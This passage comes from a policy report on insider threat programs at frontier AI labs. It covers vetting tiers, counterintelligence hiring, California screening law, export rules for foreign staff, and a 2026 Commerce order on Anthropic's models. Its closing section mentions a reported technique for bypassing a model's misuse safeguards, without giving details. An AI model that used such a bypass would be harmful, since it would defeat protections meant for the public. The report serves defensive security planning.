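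The letter also allows the senior official to be the facility security officer, who manages the contractor's protection of classified information. This saves a small contractor a salary, but it puts the program in the position that NCSC warns against. The example lab can afford a separate person for each role. Related companies may share one senior official if each cleared company appoints that person separately and the official gives DCSA a plan covering the whole group.

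### Going beyond the minimum

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework*, published in 2018, lists 19 further steps for agencies that already have a basic program. Government assessors may use maturity as evidence of a program's quality, but a company can treat the steps as a list of ideas.

The lab should take seven steps in the program's first year. It should give the program its own budget and direct access to leaders, staff it with people from varied backgrounds, and train all employees in the full range of threats. Case-tracking software would help the program's team notice patterns that build up slowly. Regular exercises would show whether HR and security know whom to call. Independent auditors should review the team's searches because its analysts can look up embarrassing facts about colleagues. The most valuable step is probably to include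 monitoring in the planning of new computer systems, so that the team sees the design of a training cluster or code repository before researchers start using it.

Another six steps are mainly upkeep. The lab should:

- measure its progress toward stated goals, such as cutting the number of people who can copy weights
- update the program when laws, research teams or computer systems change
- move staff to new threats as they appear
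- pay for continuing training
- schedule regular deliveries of records from other departments
- check whether each source of information is still useful.

The last six need more caution. Agencies can arrange regular notices from other parts of government, but a company will have to rely on whatever its government contacts can share. Agencies also aim to monitor every government device that cleared staff can use, but a lab should decide separately how far to extend monitoring to ordinary laptops. Advanced analytics can combine large amounts of data, but the software needs a stable pattern of normal work for comparison, which a research group may not have. A behavioral scientist could help analysts recognize their own biases, perhaps as a part-time adviser. Risk scores, which rate employees on their behavior and circumstances, could give false precision to weak evidence, so the lab should probably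 wait before using them. Agencies also agree to exchange information about individuals, but AI companies should share methods and warnings about attackers instead, because naming a suspected employee to a competitor could ruin an innocent person's career.

### How well the NCSC guidelines fit

NCSC offers private organizations a shorter list of nine elements. In the example lab, they would mean roughly the following:

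1. **Treat insider threat as a human problem.** The lab offers help to a researcher who is in debt or under pressure from a foreign government.
2. **Have a dedicated program.** At least a few people do this work full-time.
3. **Give the problem specialized attention and involve the whole workforce.** The team learns how research works, and all 3,000 employees learn what the team does.
4. **Include several departments.** Research joins security, HR and legal.
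5. **Appoint a top-level official.** The chief operating officer takes responsibility.
6. **Pay attention to the crown jewels.** The team starts with weights and safeguards, then moves to the most valuable unpublished methods.
7. **Encourage employees to pass concerns upward.** Research managers know what to report and what will happen next.
8. **Combine technology with other methods.** Logs can show who copied a file but not what someone said at a conference dinner.
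9. **Run exercises.** Testers with an ordinary researcher's access try to get the weights out, and executives rehearse their response.

NCSC calls this model "scalable", and the task force lets an agency run a small program with a single manager, a working group and paper files. It is less clear whether such a program would stop a capable adversary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for training methods and introduce insider threat programs at the third, which they think a company could probably reach while keeping a recognizable corporate structure. The fourth and fifth levels include government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and may require government help. A company could therefore follow all nine elements and still have far less protection than it would need against the most capable intelligence services.

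NCSC holds that an insider threat program is neither a security program nor a counterintelligence program. That view suits an exhausted or resentful employee, who may need a manager's help more than an investigation. It is less useful against a careful employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. A company that worries mainly about espionage needs to know which of these services are interested in it, what they want and how they approach people.

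The government doesn't separate counterintelligence from insider threat work as sharply as NCSC's description suggests. Its minimum standards require insider threat program staff to have counterintelligence training and access to intelligence on adversaries. A lab would benefit from a small counterintelligence group that studies the people trying to get in, and an insider threat team that deals with employees. The counterintelligence group can tell the insider threat team that recruiters are approaching chip specialists at conferences, for example, without investigating every chip specialist. If the lab can afford only one team, that team should include counterintelligence expertise, and the lab should say so openly.

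### Whom AI companies are hiring

AI companies already seem to think they need counterintelligence. Ma cites workforce data from Revelio Labs, compiled by Reuters, which show that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16. These figures probably include people who track outside attackers, so they don't measure the size of any company's insider threat team.

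Many of the recruits come from government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. For physical security, Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

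OpenAI is advertising for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance to work with HR, legal and IT on cases that may last months, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press. In early 2024, OpenAI asked for only three years' experience for a similar role. Anthropic advertises separate jobs for studying outside attackers and for handling internal cases, including sensitive interviews with staff. A similar division between counterintelligence and insider threat work would suit the example lab.

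Such people are expensive. Most of the salaries in Revelio's data fall between $200,000 and $500,000, so five full-time staff would cost the lab between $1 million and $2.5 million a year before benefits and shares. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply, so the lab may have to train some of its own engineers and HR staff for this work.

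Hiring mainly former intelligence officers has another drawback. They know how foreign services recruit people, which few others in a company do, but they are used to colleagues who hold clearances and have accepted close supervision. If the company also requires its investigators to hold a US clearance, almost all of them will be American citizens, while many of the people they investigate will not be. A respected researcher on the team, preferably one who has worked abroad, could correct some misunderstandings before they become cases.

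### How programs fail

Some insider threat programs exist only on paper. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House that included an insider threat detection program for protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their promises by the end of 2024. The average score for model weight security was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good programs but kept them secret, and several barely developed models, so the scores mostly measure disclosure. Still, an outsider could not have told whether a promised program was working. Inside the lab, one sign that it wasn't would be a team that has met every month for a year without closing a case or changing anyone's access.

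An insider threat program can lose the trust of the staff, which is the main danger of putting it under the security department. The National Insider Threat Task Force notes that in some espionage cases, colleagues admitted after an arrest that they had noticed suspicious conduct but had not wanted to be a "snitch" or had not known how to report it. Researchers from abroad may have more to fear if they think a careless report could affect a friend's visa. The task force does not consider a reporting channel secure if counterintelligence or law enforcement staff outside the program can read the reports. A lab should likewise prevent security staff outside the program from reading them, and tell employees that it has done so.

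A program can also fail because it has no authority over research systems. At OpenAI, anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their work, according to five people cited in a Reuters article published by AsiaOne. Some staff concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. In August 2026, it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, one of the sources said.

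An insider threat team could watch a shared repository like that for years and learn little, because reading other people's projects would be normal. Restricting access would help more, but only if the team has the power to ask for it. The example lab could require the team's agreement before a new repository, search tool or computing cluster opens to all staff. Research leaders could appeal to the chief executive, who would have to record the reasons for overruling the team. This would delay some projects, so the team's engineer should join the design work early and suggest any safer arrangement before researchers depend on the original one.

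## Vetting staff in proportion to their access

A company that has limited who can reach its weights and safeguards still has to decide whom to trust with that access. Vetting, or checking people's backgrounds before and during employment, can help. The most useful principle to copy from the government is to check people more closely when they could do more damage.

### How the government vets people

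The government rates a position before it vets the person who will fill it. According to *Trusted Workforce 2.0*, an official summary of the current reforms, the depth of vetting depends on the position's risk and sensitivity. Sensitivity is how much the holder could harm national security, and risk is how much they could harm the government's other work. The *PV Basics Fact Sheet* explains that a position with no effect on national security is "non-sensitive" but can still carry any level of risk.

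The government vets many people who have no access to classified information. RAND describes "public trust" positions as jobs without such access in which poor judgment or misconduct could still damage government operations or public confidence. Many jobs at an AI company are more like these than like intelligence work.

Checks range from a quick look at criminal records to long investigations with interviews. *Overbaugh Written Statement* (2026) gave Congress a year's totals for DCSA, which carries out most federal investigations. They include about 1.6 million criminal history checks, 426,400 Secret-level investigations and 142,800 Top Secret investigations. That is about 11 criminal history checks for every Top Secret investigation.

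Officials called adjudicators then evaluate the findings under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The Director of National Intelligence issued it as Security Executive Agent, the official in charge of clearance standards. The directive, *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), lists 13 areas of concern: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computers.

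A problem in one of these areas doesn't usually disqualify someone. Adjudicators consider how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, whether someone could use the conduct to pressure them, and whether it is likely to happen again. A relative abroad counts against someone only if the contact creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation, and deep ties to the United States can outweigh that risk. Adjudicators can also approve someone with a warning, or with conditions that reduce a particular risk.

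But adjudicators can refuse a clearance over a single concern, and they must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. That makes sense for secrets that nobody has a right to see, but an employer that followed the same rule could end someone's career on weak evidence.

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years, so it could miss trouble that began soon after an investigation. Continuous vetting, which checks records automatically, has replaced this system. By January 2025, agencies had enrolled the whole national security workforce and had started adding public trust staff, according to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025). The Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026), a progress report on the reforms, announced the end of periodic reinvestigations in June 2026. Someone still has to investigate each alert, however.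 Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported that after contractors complained, DCSA was gathering more information on how it resolves alerts.

A person who is refused a clearance or loses one can contest the decision. SEAD 4 requires agencies to offer at least the review procedures in Executive Order 12968. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) governs cases involving contractors' staff. They normally receive written reasons, and can reply to them and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

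### What a private employer lacks

A company can copy the grading and many of the questions, but it can't search the government's criminal and intelligence files. In *Written Testimony*, Lyons (2026) told senators that a technology company can't know whether a new employee is also paid by a program tied to the Chinese military. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organization, the 2430 Group, helps companies counter economic espionage.

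A company also has less power over the people it questions. Lying on the SF-86, the government's clearance questionnaire, is a federal crime, while someone who lies to an employer usually risks only the job. Former employers may confirm little more than dates of employment because they fear lawsuits.

Rejected candidates have fewer protections too, because companies have no equivalent of the clearance appeals system. A company could build a simple version fairly cheaply by giving reasons in writing, allowing a reply, and having someone outside the insider threat team make the final decision.

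Clearances leave gaps even at companies that have them. INSA (2026), an association for the intelligence and national security industry, points out that IT, finance and administrative staff often have privileged access to corporate networks without the scrutiny that cleared colleagues receive. At an AI company, a storage administrator with no role in training models may be able to copy one. A company should therefore grade positions by access, not by seniority or closeness to research.

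### Two designs for graduated vetting

Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in Just Security in July 2026, proposes a graduated scheme for foreign employees, but a company could use the same design for everyone. Most people would need only a check of their legal status and a search of official lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would also need a review of their "substantive contacts". This term, from arms export rules, covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, and business or financial ties there.

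The few staff who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would get the closest scrutiny. They would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, and the company would judge the results using an adapted version of SEAD 4.

The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, has produced a more detailed design. SL5 means security that could plausibly stop the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, would require a company to assign every position to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. The company would review these assignments every year and whenever a job changes significantly.

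Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the government's. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level, rising to every 13 months at the highest. Employees also accept more obligations as their access grows:

- Levels 1 and 2: they sign a nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge monitoring.
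- Level 3: they report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- Level 4: they give notice of travel and accept that some operations need two people's approval.
- Level 5: they follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after they leave.

Only people at level 5 may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. This rule may do more for security than the background checks, because it still helps when the checks miss something. The restrictions after employment look weaker because California limits non-compete agreements.

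Asking everyone for a Private SF-86 seems excessive. The company would collect intimate information about recruiters and cooks who could do it little harm, and stolen forms would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach. The government learned this in 2015, when a breach at the Office of Personnel Management compromised more than 21 million records, according to Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told*. A company should use the form only where it needs to, keep copies off its main network and delete them as soon as it can.

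Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is inherently limited, and they leave open whether it could ever be good enough against the states they have in mind. In *Personnel Screening*, the SL5 Task Force writes that a company could vet people with the most sensitive access under the private five-level scheme, or the government could investigate and judge them under its own authority. It thinks the government route would give the strongest assurance but might need a new law.

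### Three tiers at the example lab

The example lab could manage with three tiers. The hours below are assumptions about how long the first check of each person would take.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the lab checks | Staff | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Everyone else | Identity, right to work, past jobs and official lists | 2,400 | 1 | 2,400 |
| Middle | People who use unreleased models, run dangerous-capability tests or know the most valuable methods | The basic checks, plus outside work and substantive contacts | 450 | 8 | 3,600 |
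| Top | People who can move weights or switch off safeguards | The middle-tier checks, plus a long questionnaire, interviews and finances | 150 | 40 | 6,000 |

The graduated scheme takes 12,000 hours in total, or about six people's work for a year. Giving all 3,000 staff the top-tier check would take 120,000 hours, or 60 people's work. Half the hours in the graduated scheme still go to checking the 150 people who could do the most damage.

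Repeating every check in full at the intervals in the SL5 draft, assuming 15 months for the middle tier, would take about 10,000 hours a year. Repeat checks should go faster than first checks, but even if they took half the time, they would occupy two or three people. An insider threat team of five could not do that on top of its other work, so the lab would probably need an outside screening firm.

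Reducing access would cut the vetting work. If engineers redesigned the systems so that only 100 people could move weights or switch off safeguards, and the other 50 moved to the middle tier, the lab would save 1,600 hours on the first round and have fewer people who could misuse that access.

The middle tier works only if the lab has already restricted who can see its training methods. If all 3,000 employees can read the same experiment logs, a closer check of 450 of them protects very little. Staff also change projects often, and a researcher who joins a sensitive project may not be able to wait weeks for a check. The SL5 draft allows provisional access with extra safeguards. For example, a lab could let the newcomer start right away but withhold permission to copy weights until the check is finished.

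The lab would also need standards for judging what it finds. Six of the 13 SEAD 4 areas transfer fairly well to a company: personal conduct, finances, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computers. The lab should drop sexual behavior, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions, because asking about them would invite discrimination claims.

The remaining three areas need rewriting. Khawam and Schnabel would have labs consider foreign preference, but it makes little sense to mark down a citizen of another country for preferring that country or for lacking allegiance to the United States. The lab could replace both areas with a question about undisclosed obligations to another company or a government. It should keep foreign influence but ask about actual pressure and ties, because discrimination law limits what an employer can do with nationality alone.

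### California's background-check law

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer hires a screening firm to look into someone's character or reputation. Under its main section, published on FindLaw, the employer must tell the person in a separate document, before ordering a report, that it may cover their character, reputation, personal characteristics and way of life. The document must also name the firm and describe the investigation. The person must then consent in writing, and can ask for a copy of the report, which the employer must send within three business days of receiving it.

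The person can also inspect the screening firm's file, according to CalChamber's employer guide *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*. The California Civil Code's *Remedies* (2010) section lets someone who sues individually over a mistake recover actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If the example lab used a faulty form for the 150 and each of them sued separately and won, it would owe at least $1.5 million.

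The law also makes continuous vetting by private employers awkward. A bill in the California Legislature (2019) would have let employers get one consent for repeated or ongoing reports. The 2025 text of the law has no such provision, so a careful employer will probably ask for consent before each new report. For credit reports, California Civil Code *§ 1785.20.5* requires an employer to give written notice and identify a specific legal basis for using the report. One permitted basis covers jobs with access to trade secrets, so the lab could probably check the 150 but not everyone.

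Lyons argues that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign ties, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He wants Congress to override the law. His worry is reasonable, because a foreign agent who read the report would learn which contacts the investigators had found and missed, and the agent's handlers could use this to prepare the next candidate better.

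But the law doesn't forbid these checks, and it allows some secrecy. The California Civil Code's *Obligations Of Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies* (2009, an older print) lets a firm withhold some sources it consulted only for the report, unless the person being checked sues. The disclosure and copying rules don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. A lab's own staff can also interview references without hiring a firm, although other privacy and employment rules would still apply.

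Privacy is a good reason to keep the law. In its findings in the California Civil Code's *California § 1786*, the legislature calls on screening firms to be fair, impartial and respectful of privacy. Investigators can confuse two people with the same name, especially when the name has several spellings in English, and often only the candidate can spot the error. A candidate who never sees the report could lose one job offer after another without learning why.

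Khawam and Schnabel suggest overriding only the procedural rules that cause trouble, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. That is better than removing the protections altogether. In exchange, Congress should probably require an independent reviewer who can read whatever the company withholds. Congress would also have to change federal law, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires an employer to give someone a copy of a background report before rejecting them based on it.

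### How government help might work

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 mentions "assisting with personnel vetting" without explaining how. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep sensitive findings to itself and give labs recommendations about access. A request from the example lab might then go like this:

1. The lab asks each of the 150 for written consent and sends their names, birth dates and roles to one agency.
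2. The agency searches law enforcement and intelligence records, and makes sure that any match is the right person.
3. The agency recommends full access, limited access or further checks, but does not send the evidence.
4. The lab decides what the person may do.
5. The employee can respond, if the lab and the agency have agreed on a way to do so.

Supplying the names is itself risky, because a list of everyone who can copy a company's weights would be very useful to a spy. The White House told agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", so the lab can reasonably ask to send the list only once. Staff will probably also need to consent in writing, because the Privacy Act restricts what agencies can disclose about citizens and permanent residents without their written consent.

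The lab, as the employer, would formally make the decision, but a manager who receives an unexplained recommendation to limit someone's access will almost always follow it. Officials also have reason to be overcautious, since they may be blamed for approving a spy but face no consequences for wrongly excluding an engineer. If they also resolve every doubt against the employee, as SEAD 4 requires for clearances, the lab could lose good people for little reason.

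The lab should also interpret a favorable answer carefully, because it could mean either that the agency looked closely at someone and found nothing wrong or that it has no records on them. The agency will often have no records on recent graduates from abroad. The lab should insist that the agency say which is the case, and should rely on its own interviews when there are no records.

The employee would have very little recourse, because the clearance review procedures would not automatically cover someone who had never applied for a clearance. Before sending any names, the lab should get the agency to agree to describe the general nature of a concern, correct factual mistakes, and have a second official review disputed cases. While a concern is unresolved, the lab could move the employee to other work at the same pay.

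As one of the officials in charge of the partnerships, the Director of National Intelligence could write such rules for all the companies. The director also sets the rules for security clearances, according to ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024).

### Whether agencies have the capacity

DCSA has much more spare capacity for investigations than the system had a decade ago. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) heard that after the breach at the Office of Personnel Management, the backlog reached about 750,000 investigations and a Top Secret clearance took about two years. Overbaugh wrote that the number of pending initial investigations had fallen to about 100,000 by January 2026, the lowest ever. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) described DCSA's investigations in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026 as the fastest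 in over a decade.

Vetting the top tiers of staff at the leading AI companies would add little to this workload. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each sent 150 names, the 900 cases would equal 0.6 percent of DCSA's yearly Top Secret investigations. If they each sent 3,000, the 18,000 cases would equal about 13 percent, which would be much harder to absorb.

But the headline speed may not apply to AI researchers. The council measures the fastest 90 percent of cases, and people who have lived in several countries are probably overrepresented among the slowest 10 percent, because their records and contacts are harder to check. Investigation is also only part of the wait, and the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) tracks the time for the whole process separately. According to Legis1, the Government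 Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that agencies had missed their timeliness goals in nearly every phase.

*The Clearance Office's Numbers Are Mostly Wrong* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the GAO found 63 percent of ODNI's clearance statistics inaccurate or incomplete. Published averages may therefore be unreliable, and a company should instead ask for a deadline for its own cases.

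AI companies would also compete with agencies for attention. CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). DCSA is also still replacing its old computer systems. According to Legis1, the new system was supposed to be working in 2019 and is projected to cost $4.6 billion. DCSA now aims to retire one of the main old systems by the end of September 2027.

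AI may shorten some of the work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes a DCSA official who said the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. This will probably help most with sorting records and finding gaps in forms, and less with judging whether a friendship with a former colleague in Beijing is a security risk.

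The Pentagon has already struggled with that kind of question. Sternstein (2026) reported in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the Pentagon's inspector general found two overseers were not enough to vet 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries. The Pentagon then announced that computers would screen the academics it funds. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told Sternstein that such tools help find patterns in large amounts of data, but that human analysts have to judge context and intent. An AI company needs that judgment about its researchers, so a shortage of skilled analysts may matter more than DCSA's total caseload.

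### People who turn after they are hired

Hiring checks can find only what happened before a person was hired. Manning and Snowden both held security clearances. In 2011, the Chinese wind turbine company Sinovel recruited an employee of American Superconductor, which made control software for its turbines, to hand over the source code. Sinovel was American Superconductor's largest customer, so contact with it would have looked like ordinary business. Lyons reports that American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and shrank from over 900 employees to under 300.

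Continuous vetting can detect an arrest or a serious debt between periodic checks, but not growing resentment or a quiet offer at a conference. Under the SL5 draft, a weight custodian recruited by an adversary just after a check could go 13 months before the next one, unless monitoring raised an alarm sooner.

People usually know that they are under pressure before their employer does, so a lab should make it safe for them to say so. Under SEAD 4, when a concern arises about someone who already holds a clearance, adjudicators consider whether the person reported it voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and sought help. A lab could follow this model by promising that nobody will lose pay for reporting an approach by a foreign service or a threat to their family. An employee who has accepted money to steal the weights is unlikely to come forward, so the lab also needs to make sure that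 no employee can take them alone.

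## Employing foreign nationals under these rules

The government designed its vetting for citizens, and many people who build frontier models are not citizens. Khawam and Schnabel's Just Security article cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group includes naturalized citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, none of whom are foreign persons under export law.

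Newer figures measure different things. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, looked at where researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference, earned their first degrees. Among the strongest researchers working at US institutions, 38 percent had studied in China and 37 percent in the United States. Khawam and Schnabel also give 38 percent, but as the share of all authors at leading conferences in 2024, wherever they work, so a quoted 38 percent could refer to either group.

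No leading lab publishes how many of its staff are foreign persons, which is the number an insider threat program needs most. Suppose 60 of the 150 people at the example lab who can move model weights or switch off safeguards are foreign persons. The lab has to follow both discrimination law, which limits how far it can treat those 60 differently, and export law, which sometimes requires it to do so.

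### What discrimination law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by national origin, which includes where a person or their ancestors came from. 8 U.S.C. 1324b bars discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing, and protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most recent permanent residents. A lab therefore can't reject a better-qualified refugee for not being a US citizen, although it may prefer an equally qualified citizen.

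The second law does not protect people on temporary work visas from citizenship-status discrimination. A lab may decline to sponsor any visas at all. But if it sponsored French engineers and turned away equally good Chinese ones, it would risk a claim of national-origin discrimination under Title VII.

Both laws have exceptions. Under section 1324b, an employer may require citizenship to comply with a law, regulation, executive order or government contract, or if the Attorney General decides that citizenship is essential for doing business with a government agency. Title VII has a narrower exception for jobs subject to a national security requirement under a statute or executive order.

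A cleared contractor can use these exceptions because the government generally gives clearances only to citizens. If the example lab had 40 people on a classified contract, it could reserve those 40 jobs for citizens, but not the other 2,960. An AI company with no classified work usually has no citizenship requirement that would qualify it for an exception. Neither its own view that citizens are safer nor advice from an agency is enough. The vetting partnerships in the June 2026 presidential memorandum are voluntary, so joining one probably would not create an exception unless the company signed a contract that required citizenship.

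Companies have got into trouble by assuming that export law exempts them from anti-discrimination law. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had combined its export and right-to-work checks and had demanded foreign passports from permanent residents. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that the company had turned away refugees and people with asylum because it misread export rules, but dropped the case in 2025. Enforcement may vary between administrations, but the law has not changed, and rejected candidates can bring complaints themselves.

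### When sharing knowledge is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology with military uses. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. A conversation can count as a release, as can letting someone look at equipment if doing so reveals how it works.

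An employer needs a license to share technology with a foreign national only if it would need one to send that technology to the person's country. For someone with ties to several countries, the most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines which country applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. If that person comes to work in the United States and keeps the British residency, releasing technology to them counts as an export to the United Kingdom.

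The State Department's rules for weapons technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter. They treat a release as an export to every country where the person holds permanent residency or has ever held citizenship. An engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian is Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR.

Both sets of rules exempt published research and fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish. Secret training methods don't qualify, but they need a license only if they fall under a specific control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule in force since November 19 removed the specific control on model weights, an export classification that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and its successor never enforced.

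A foreign engineer at the example lab therefore probably doesn't need a license today just to handle weights. Access to advanced chip designs or to a model's answers is more likely to require one. Khawam and Schnabel point out that testing whether an unreleased model can help someone build a chemical weapon might give the tester controlled information. The lab cannot always predict whether an answer will fall under the EAR, the ITAR or neither.

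### Technology control plans

Chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have dealt with this problem for decades by writing technology control plans, which set out who may reach controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan. At the example lab, they might look like this:

| Element | What the lab would do |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | The chief operating officer signs the plan and can delay a project that breaks it |
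| Physical security | Staff without authorization cannot enter rooms where colleagues work on controlled chip designs |
| Information security | The lab restricts the relevant files and logs what people ask its internal models, as well as the answers |
| Personnel screening | An export officer checks each person's status and official lists of restricted people |
| Training | Researchers learn that explaining a design to a colleague can be an export |
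| Self-evaluation | Someone from another department tests the controls every year |

Logging a model's answers is the main change from an older plan, because an AI model can produce a controlled document that did not exist until someone asked for it. An aircraft maker's controlled drawings already exist, so the company can label them and record who opens them.

If someone does need a license, the lab has to apply for that person separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) state that BIS returns any application that names more than one person. The lab must submit the person's passport, visa, work authorization and resume, along with a technology control plan and a letter describing exactly what the person will learn and do. The resume must cover military service and explain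 any gaps. If all 60 foreign persons in the top group needed a license, the lab would have to prepare 60 applications.

BIS's policy is to approve a license application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts its conditions. The employer then reports once a year on the foreign national's visa and job. If the foreign national gets a green card, the employer no longer needs the license.

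### The "substantive contacts" test

Section 126.18 of the ITAR is often cited as a model for judging people by what they do. It lets certain employers share defense technology with staff of other nationalities if they have a security clearance from the host government, or if the employer screens them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries such as China. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. Substantive contacts include regular travel to such a country, a home or income there, and continuing personal or business ties.

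An American AI company can borrow this test but can't rely on the exemption, because Section 126.18 covers only foreign companies, governments and international organizations that already have approval to receive US defense technology. For example, it lets an approved British manufacturer share that technology with an Indian employee.

The test is also stricter than it looks. If an employee has substantive contacts with people from a restricted country, the rule presumes a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. Someone who calls their parents in Shanghai every week and visits them every year could easily meet that description. A lab that adopted the test word for word would restrict many of its Chinese staff because they keep in touch with their families. It should use the list to decide what to ask about, then consider whether a particular contact gives someone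 a way to pressure the employee or gives the employee a reason to help that person.

Chinese citizens without green cards are the hardest case under both sets of export rules. The EAR has exceptions that allow some unlicensed releases to citizens of partner countries, but Khawam and Schnabel found no comparable exception for China. The ITAR has a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel suggest keeping such employees away from work meant to elicit weapons-related answers from a model, but not from models in general. That seems right, because a researcher loses a few projects and an accidental violation becomes much less likely. To stay within discrimination law, the lab should base the restriction on export status, so that a colleague born in China who has a green card can still run the tests.

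### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

In June 2026, the government showed it could abruptly extend these limits to a whole model. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, a version without some of those safeguards, was for a smaller group of organizations that defend computer systems.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen its customers by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all of them.

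The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and no one had publicly accused a foreign employee of anything. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique, which revealed minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Staff who had nothing to do with the problem lost access because the government chose to address it through export law.

Lawyers found the order surprising. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used those grounds to require a license for every foreign person in the world. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS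 had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On June 18, a congressional letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) questioned what the new approach would mean for other AI companies.

On June 26, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For a few days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was built for the public.

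The department withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, after 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which specifically covers deemed exports. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. None of those reported commitments concerned vetting foreign staff. The department kept the option of restoring the controls.

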